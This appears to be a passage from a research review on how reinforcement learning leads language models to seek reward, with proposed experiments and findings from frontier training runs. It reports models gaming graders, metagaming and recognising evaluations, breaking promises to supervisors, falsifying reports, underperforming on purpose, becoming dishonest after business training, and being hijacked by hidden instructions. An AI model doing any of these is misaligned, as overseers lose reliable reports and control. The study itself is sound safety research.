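An action's probability rises faster the more its reward exceeds the average and the more common the action already is. If two actions earn equal rewards, the one that was more likely at the start therefore comes to dominate. The optimum under a KL penalty instead keeps the ratio between equally rewarded actions fixed. Geodesic notes that the exact dynamics depend on how the model represents its probabilities, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a real network.

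When rewards are unequal, the starting point matters only for a while. Suppose a faithful attempt earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, a hack always earns 1, and anything else earns 0. If the model starts with 10% faithful attempts and 1% hacks, the faithful action's score rises about eight times as fast as the hack's. Once 95% of attempts are faithful and 4% are hacks, the average reward is 0.8, so the faithful action's score stops rising while the hack's continues to rise. In this example, the hack always wins eventually. With small batches, a few lucky hacks early on can also push a run towards hacking from a starting point that would otherwise have looked safe.

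The same mathematics applies to motives. If a wish to help the user and a wish for reward lead to identical behaviour during training, both are rewarded equally, and whichever was stronger at the start tends to grow. Runs in which different motives grow look the same throughout training and differ only in new situations.

Variety could also matter by separating motives, a possibility *Physics of RL* leaves out. Two motives that lead to the same reward on one task may lead to different rewards on another, and a varied mix is more likely to include tasks where the rewards differ. Variety could then favour a wish to help if the graders on those tasks are sound, or a wish for reward if they are easy to fool.

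### One general strategy or many separate tricks

Yudelson and Ivanov conjecture instead that varied exploits teach a model only separate techniques. But the lack of broader misalignment in their models is weaker evidence against the variety hypothesis than it might seem, because a reward-seeker need not be malicious. It would probably cheat on new coding tasks and behave well on questions about its views, which is roughly what their models did. However, the models often gave up after the first exploit they came up with, which looks more like applying familiar tricks than a determined search for reward.

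OpenAI's beneficial-trait study is some evidence that variety isn't always necessary. Training on health conversations alone showed no sign of transferring less than training on all 12 domains, though the average gains aren't directly comparable because the evaluations differed. In both cases the rewards were for good behaviour, and the standard RL mix made up the other 95% of training, so a model trained only on health conversations might have turned out differently.

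### What leaving out one domain would show

The numerical example makes it possible to work out what a leave-one-out experiment would find if the variety hypothesis were true. Suppose a mix has ten domains with ten environments each, and transfer is the same within and between domains:

| Training mix | Environments | Strategy that wins |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains | 100 | Reward-seeking |
| Any nine | 90 | Reward-seeking |
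| Any four | 40 | Local skills |
| Any one | 10 | Local skills |

Training on a mix of ten domains could produce a reward-seeker even if experiments correctly showed that removing any one domain made no difference and that training on any one domain alone had no effect.

A smaller mix could give the opposite impression, that each domain is responsible for the whole effect. With three domains of 20 environments each, the full mix has 60, and removing any one domain leaves 40, below the boundary of about 50. The three leave-one-out effects would then add up to three times the actual change.

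The competing views make different predictions:

| View | Train on one domain | Leave one domain out | More environments, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety favours a general strategy | Little effect | Little effect in a large mix | General behaviour increases |
| One domain is responsible | Large effect for that domain only | Large effect for that domain only | Depends on that domain's share |
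| Each domain is enough by itself | Large effect for every domain | Little effect | Little change |
| Varied exploits teach separate tricks | That domain's tricks | Loss of that domain's tricks | Little or no general change |

A null result from leaving out one domain therefore has several possible explanations. Adding arms trained on a single domain rules out some of them, and removing domains in groups until few are left would show any threshold in the number of domains. But smaller mixes also involve less training or more repetition, so the comparison in the last column is decisive.

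### A test of variety at fixed compute

This experiment could train separate copies of one model on 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments, with the same number of updates, tokens and distinct problems in each arm. The number of problems should be the same because a model that sees the same few problems repeatedly might memorise them. Each run should draw its own random set of environments from a larger pool, so that the single-environment result doesn't depend mostly on which environment the researchers picked. Two more arms could compare 16 coding environments with 16 spread over several domains, to separate the effect of the number of environments from that of the number of domains.

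Grader quality is the hardest factor to keep equal across runs. If 2% of the environments in the pool have an exploitable grader, a run with one environment has a 2% chance of including such a grader, while a run with 64 has a chance of about 73%. Cheating would then rise with variety only because varied mixes are more likely to contain a bad grader. Researchers could prevent this by using only environments with audited graders, or by making the same share of problems exploitable in every run.

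The runs also have to be long enough to show the effect of variety. At fixed compute, each of 100 environments gets a hundredth of the updates. In the numerical example, this cuts the initial push on reward-seeking by about half and the push on each local skill by a factor of 100. Variety helps reward-seeking only by slowing the local skills that compete with it. With 100 environments, reward-seeking takes over only after nearly 30 times as much training as a single-environment run needs to raise its local skill from 0.2 to 0.8. A short experiment could easily show less reward-seeking in the varied arm, which would make variety look protective.

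*Physics of RL* proposes making the effect easier to produce at small scale. Researchers would first use supervised training to make reward-seeking reasoning more common, and choose environments where it gives an advantage. They would then measure skills and transfer in single-environment runs, and check whether runs with more environments need less of this preparation before reward-seeking becomes dominant. If the equations are roughly right, raising the starting rate of reward-seeking tenfold should lower the critical number of environments about tenfold, which is a more specific prediction than a general upward trend.

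The outcome measures should come from environments outside the pool and cover both reward-seeking and useful general habits, such as checking one's work. With five runs at each of the four sizes and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, a straight-line fit against the logarithm of the number of environments could reliably detect a rise of about 8 points from the smallest arm to the largest. The true standard deviation is likely to be higher because each run draws different environments. If it were 10 points, the smallest rise the fit could reliably detect would be about 17 points.

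## Whether small experiments predict what happens in frontier training

Most of the experiments described so far trained fairly small open models on a narrow set of tasks, often for no more than a few hundred updates. A frontier laboratory trains a much larger model on many domains at once and adds safety training along the way. An effect from a small run could shrink, vanish or grow in frontier training. Laboratories have found that dispositions change during production RL, but they have rarely identified which domain caused the change.

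### How laboratory pipelines differ

Each of the main differences could bias a small result in either direction:

| Difference | Why a small run might overstate an effect | Why it might understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Small models may change more under the same training | They may be unable to work out what a grader wants |
| Earlier safety training | Without it, bad behaviour may spread more easily | There is less good behaviour for RL to erode |
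| Number of environments | One harmful environment can make up the whole run | A general strategy may need many environments to develop |
| Length of RL | Some early effects fade with more training | Slow effects have no time to appear |
| Grader quality | Researchers often leave flaws in the grader on purpose | A study with sound graders leaves out flaws that a large mix contains |
| Alignment training mixed into RL | It could counteract the change | It could teach the model to pay attention to its grader |

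The evidence on size mostly suggests that experiments on small models overestimate the harm in larger ones. Cheating spread less in gpt-oss-120b than in Olmo 7B, and Sabbaghi and colleagues found that safety scores fell less in larger models. But a behaviour that depends on understanding how a grader works may appear only in capable models. Kutasov and colleagues developed their alignment methods mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

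Experiments that leave out earlier safety training probably exaggerate harm too. When OpenAI trained o3-mini to give bad advice, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

Longer training can offset the diluting effect of adding more environments. In Shen's experiments, models took longer to learn to break rules when only a quarter of the tasks rewarded it, but they still learned. An effect may therefore appear much sooner in a study that trains only on the harmful environment than in frontier training, and a study of a realistic mix may end before the effect appears. Even a small share of the mix can matter, since OpenAI changed a model's behaviour on many tests by replacing 5% of its RL.

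Grader quality may be the largest difference between small experiments and frontier training. Experiments on reward hacking usually reward cheating on every task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. It also sometimes exploited answers left in the environment, such as by recovering a reference solution from a project's version history. These conditions are far from those of an experiment where cheating always works, but at a rate of 0.1%, a run of ten million episodes would still include 10,000 with such speculation about graders. Nobody has tested whether rare flaws in a very long run have the same effect as constant flaws in a short one.

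Khursheed and colleagues found that rewarding a model during RL for following its constitution slowed harmful changes but did not stop them. Small experiments without this alignment training may therefore overstate how fast a model changes more than how much it eventually changes.

### Measuring reward-seeking in a production run

The most detailed evidence from a frontier run concerns reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints from a capability RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. They describe the work in a paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and a shorter post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

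The researchers changed what the model believed about its grader to test whether it cared about the grader or the user. They used synthetic document fine-tuning because a capable model may recognise a test if the prompt states the grader's preference. The documents describe the grader's preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the model can't imitate what it reads.

Changing one belief is not enough, because a model that learns that graders reward a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too and adopt it to please them. In early tests, the researchers saw a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership make this kind of inference. It read that EU law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

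They therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader wants a feature *f*, such as double quotation marks, and that another authority wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy's code shows the feature, *G* is the grader and *D* is the other authority, then

$$\text{Grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

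A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A general liking for double quotation marks raises both rates and cancels out.

The features were three choices of Python style with no right answer. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The researchers expected the law to matter least. Covering every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions required 36 fine-tuned copies of each of the four checkpoints. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, half for each authority in its pair.

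Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap against each of the three other authorities rose from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

The stable gaps do not completely rule out that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better. If a model had no preference between users and OpenAI's leadership, its gap would stay near zero however well it learned the documents, but better learning would make an existing preference for the grader more visible. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

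They then tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
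|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the belief that graders reward finishing the task had little effect. The change came from the belief that graders reward honesty, which led a model that usually broke its promise to keep it. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought its grader rewarded, at least in situations like those in the documents.

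### Whether the measure works

To validate the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right authority every time. On the other three evaluations, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users.

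They also tested two reward hackers that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently on coding tasks. These are the average grader gaps for one style feature on short Python problems:

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

This is consistent with Redwood's separate judgment that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. The documents never mentioned the models' exploits, so the increase suggests a broader tendency to focus on the grader than memorising a few tricks would produce. But the experiment only compared a model before and after RL. A control copy trained on the same tasks with the exploits patched would show how much of the increase came from learning to cheat and how much from coding RL in general.

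The result is compatible with Yudelson and Ivanov's finding that reward hackers built from the same two models showed no wider misalignment, because a model can seek reward without being malicious.

### What one run over many domains can show

Safety training can't have caused the rise in o3's grader gap, because the run included none. But as with the longer RL run of Olmo 3.1, comparing checkpoints can't show which domains caused the change. The gap could follow the same curve if the coding environments caused the entire rise, if every domain contributed a little, or if the variety of environments made reward-seeking worthwhile.

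Reward-seeking in coding tests does not show that training on coding caused it. A model that learned to think about graders while solving math problems might also do so when it writes code. The researchers chose coding tests partly because they expected reward-seeking to be easiest to see there.

The result also comes from only one run, so the paper's probability of 1.000 that the average gap increased covers only the uncertainty from test samples. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that other setups could give different results. vigji did not find reward-seeking in Olmo 3, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

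### More reasoning about oversight, but no malicious persona

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an OpenAI study, examines the written reasoning of models from the same o3 run. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut.

During this part of the RL, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment environments. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because on the report-falsification test metagaming steadily increased while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

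The effect depended on incentives. In one test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. Over training, it reasoned more about being evaluated in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

The increase in metagaming did not bring a general increase in harmful behaviour. On a test that invites the model to misreport its interest in power, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended near where it started. OpenAI found no sign of a malicious persona like the one that appeared in models it had trained to give bad advice. The model also gave no misaligned answers to two sets of questions from Anthropic's study of reward hacking.

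This result shows that a model can become much more attentive to its grader without cheating often or turning malicious. But successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this part of the run, so the result provides little evidence about whether emergent misalignment would follow if a frontier model learned to cheat on many of its tasks, as models did in the small experiments.

The study also compares the late capability checkpoint with the released o3:

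| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reports | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |

Later training nearly eliminated one misaligned behaviour and increased another. A small experiment that stops after capability RL could therefore predict behaviour at that stage correctly and still greatly overestimate or underestimate misaligned behaviour in the released model. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped metagaming on the first test or just stopped writing about it.

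Safety training before capability RL does not necessarily prevent the change either. OpenAI reports in a footnote that it saw more reasoning about the reward process after giving safety-trained models further capability training, though it has not studied this in depth.

Anthropic observed something similar in another model family. Speculation about graders increased during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, even in some tasks that gave no explicit sign of grading. Anthropic found no clear cases of this overt speculation in the final model, and misleading claims about finished work were less common than in earlier models. However, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model asked to review the assessment, pointed out that no evaluation tested specifically for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

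### The training that Anthropic dropped

The same system card contains a rare public statement that particular training made a production model less honest. Claude Opus 4.7's training included business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic writes that "we discovered that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and that it removed this part of the training for Opus 4.8.

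The remark explains results on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs found no clear cases of the concerning behaviour that earlier system cards had discussed. But starting from $500, Opus 4.8 also made less money:

| Model | Final balance, maximum effort | Final balance, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
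| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was more susceptible to scammers and worse at negotiating.

Comparing the two released models gives weak evidence that the dropped training caused the dishonesty. Opus 4.8 was a new model, and it improved on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, including some with no obvious connection to business. Other changes to its training could have produced much of that improvement. The fall in business performance makes it more credible that removing the training had a real effect, since a model would probably lose skills it no longer practised. But some of the profit may have been lost because the model behaved more honestly.

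The words "we discovered" suggest that Anthropic had better evidence than this comparison. Anthropic says it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment, but the system card gives no details of an experiment on this training. Without the experimental arms, seeds and effect sizes, an outsider can't tell how large the contribution to dishonesty was.

The statement also doesn't establish which part of the training was responsible, because business tasks and training against adversarial agents were removed together. A domain in which bluffing can be profitable may teach dishonesty only if grading is based on profit alone. Anthropic is working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. If that works, the earlier problem probably came from how the tasks rewarded the model, not from business as a subject.

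Opus 4.8 was also less robust in some other ways. In computer-use tests without extra safeguards, single attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7 (both with extended reasoning). Dropping the adversarial training could have contributed to this, but the system card doesn't say so.

### What laboratories test for themselves

Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's usual procedure. When researchers suspect that an RL environment is causing a problem, they run ablations with and without that environment. They look for a remedy that also works on tests unlike the training data, then apply it in a large-scale run and watch for the expected improvement and unexpected side effects.

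This procedure is the leave-one-out comparison outside researchers would most like to see, followed by a check at full scale. If Anthropic kept a record of which small ablations correctly predicted the large run, it would be better evidence on whether small experiments extrapolate than any published experiment. The public account describes the procedure but not how often its predictions are correct.

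The published cases are also likely to be those where the environment had a clear effect. A laboratory has little reason to write about an environment that it suspected, tested and found harmless, yet those cases are just as informative about whether domains usually matter. Laboratories may not have reliable unpublished answers either. In a later post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and calls the work "unsettled science".

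### The argument over extrapolation

The best argument for trusting small experiments is that some effects follow almost directly from the reward. If a guess can earn a point and "I don't know" never can, RL favours guessing at any model size. Likewise, RL favours exceeding a limit on requests that the grader doesn't enforce, provided the model discovers that doing so earns more reward. A larger model might discover this sooner.

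Some results also agree across scales. Learning to cheat increased the grader gap in both of Redwood's models, the gap rose during o3's production run, and Anthropic saw more speculation about graders while training Opus 4.8. These results come from different measures and conditions, so they don't confirm one another in detail, but they make it unlikely that attention to the grader is just an artefact of small laboratory setups.

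The main argument against extrapolating from small experiments to frontier training is that results often fail to carry over even between models of similar size. Training with random rewards improved Qwen's math performance but lowered Llama's, and results conflict on whether learning to cheat through reward hacking changes a model's other behaviour. If an effect in Olmo doesn't predict what happens in gpt-oss, there is little reason to expect it to do so for a frontier model with a different training history.

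Measurements may also become less reliable as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real deployment data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. If a large model behaves well because it recognises a test, its training could look harmless even though the same training visibly changed a smaller model. Højmark and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this problem, but they doubt it will always work, because a future model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs. They also had to refine their documents extensively to get reliable results, so finding no grader gap in a new model might only mean that the documents had not worked.

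How far to extrapolate from small experiments should therefore depend on the claim. If a flaw in the reward produces a narrow effect in a small model, it seems reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction in a frontier model, unless other training counteracts it. Predictions that an effect will spread to unrelated behaviour deserve much less confidence, because this spread has varied so much between models. Small runs alone are not enough evidence to predict the size of an effect in a frontier model or to rank domains by how much harm they do there.

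### Experiments that would test it

Repeating the same experiment at several model sizes would test extrapolation most directly. Researchers would compare two training arms, such as one with agentic tasks and one without, on models of 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters from one family, then fit a line to the effect against the logarithm of model size. With five seeds per arm at each size, this takes 40 runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points and the trend stays linear, the 95% margin of error for the predicted effect is about 8 points at 256 billion parameters and 13 points at 4 trillion.

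So even a fairly expensive ladder could predict only large effects at sizes far beyond its top rung, and its predictions would fail for a behaviour that appears suddenly at some size. The same tasks are also harder for some models than for others. If the smallest model solves 5% of the problems and the largest solves 80%, they learn from very different numbers of successful answers. Researchers could choose problems with similar starting success rates at each size, but the problems would then differ between rungs. Running the ladder both ways would show whether the choice matters.

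Researchers could test whether small experiments predict frontier training by registering predictions before training runs that laboratories already plan to do. They would write down which dispositions they expect to change, in which direction and by how much, based only on small experiments. Afterwards they would publish every prediction, including the wrong ones. Someone guessing the direction of 20 independent changes would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. But 20 measurements of one model are not independent, so convincing evidence would require predictions about several runs. Researchers should also compare their predictions with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will behave like the last one.

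Even if small experiments correctly predicted a change in a large run, that would not prove that a particular domain caused it, because a large run can differ from its predecessor in many ways. To test the cause, a laboratory could train several copies of a late checkpoint from a production run. Some would continue with the full training mix, some would have other tasks in place of the agentic ones, and some would keep the agentic prompts but use stricter graders. All the copies would share the production model's size and training history, which no small experiment can reproduce.

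Suppose the full run takes 10,000 updates and each branch lasts 500. Three arms with four seeds each would take 6,000 updates in total, fewer than one new full run. If the standard deviation between branches is 5 points, the experiment would reliably detect differences of about 10 points. The true standard deviation might be smaller because the branches share most of their training history, but for the same reason the result would apply only to that history.

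A late branch could also miss a domain's main effect. If agentic tasks taught a model to break rules early in the run, removing them for the last 500 updates might change nothing, especially since Shen found such behaviour hard to train away. The laboratory should therefore also start some branches from an early checkpoint and run them longer. It should test every branch before and after the usual alignment training, because o3's behaviour changed so much between the end of capability RL and release. It could measure the grader gap in each branch to find out which domains increase reward-seeking. This would take at least two more fine-tuned copies per branch, one for each direction of the implanted beliefs.
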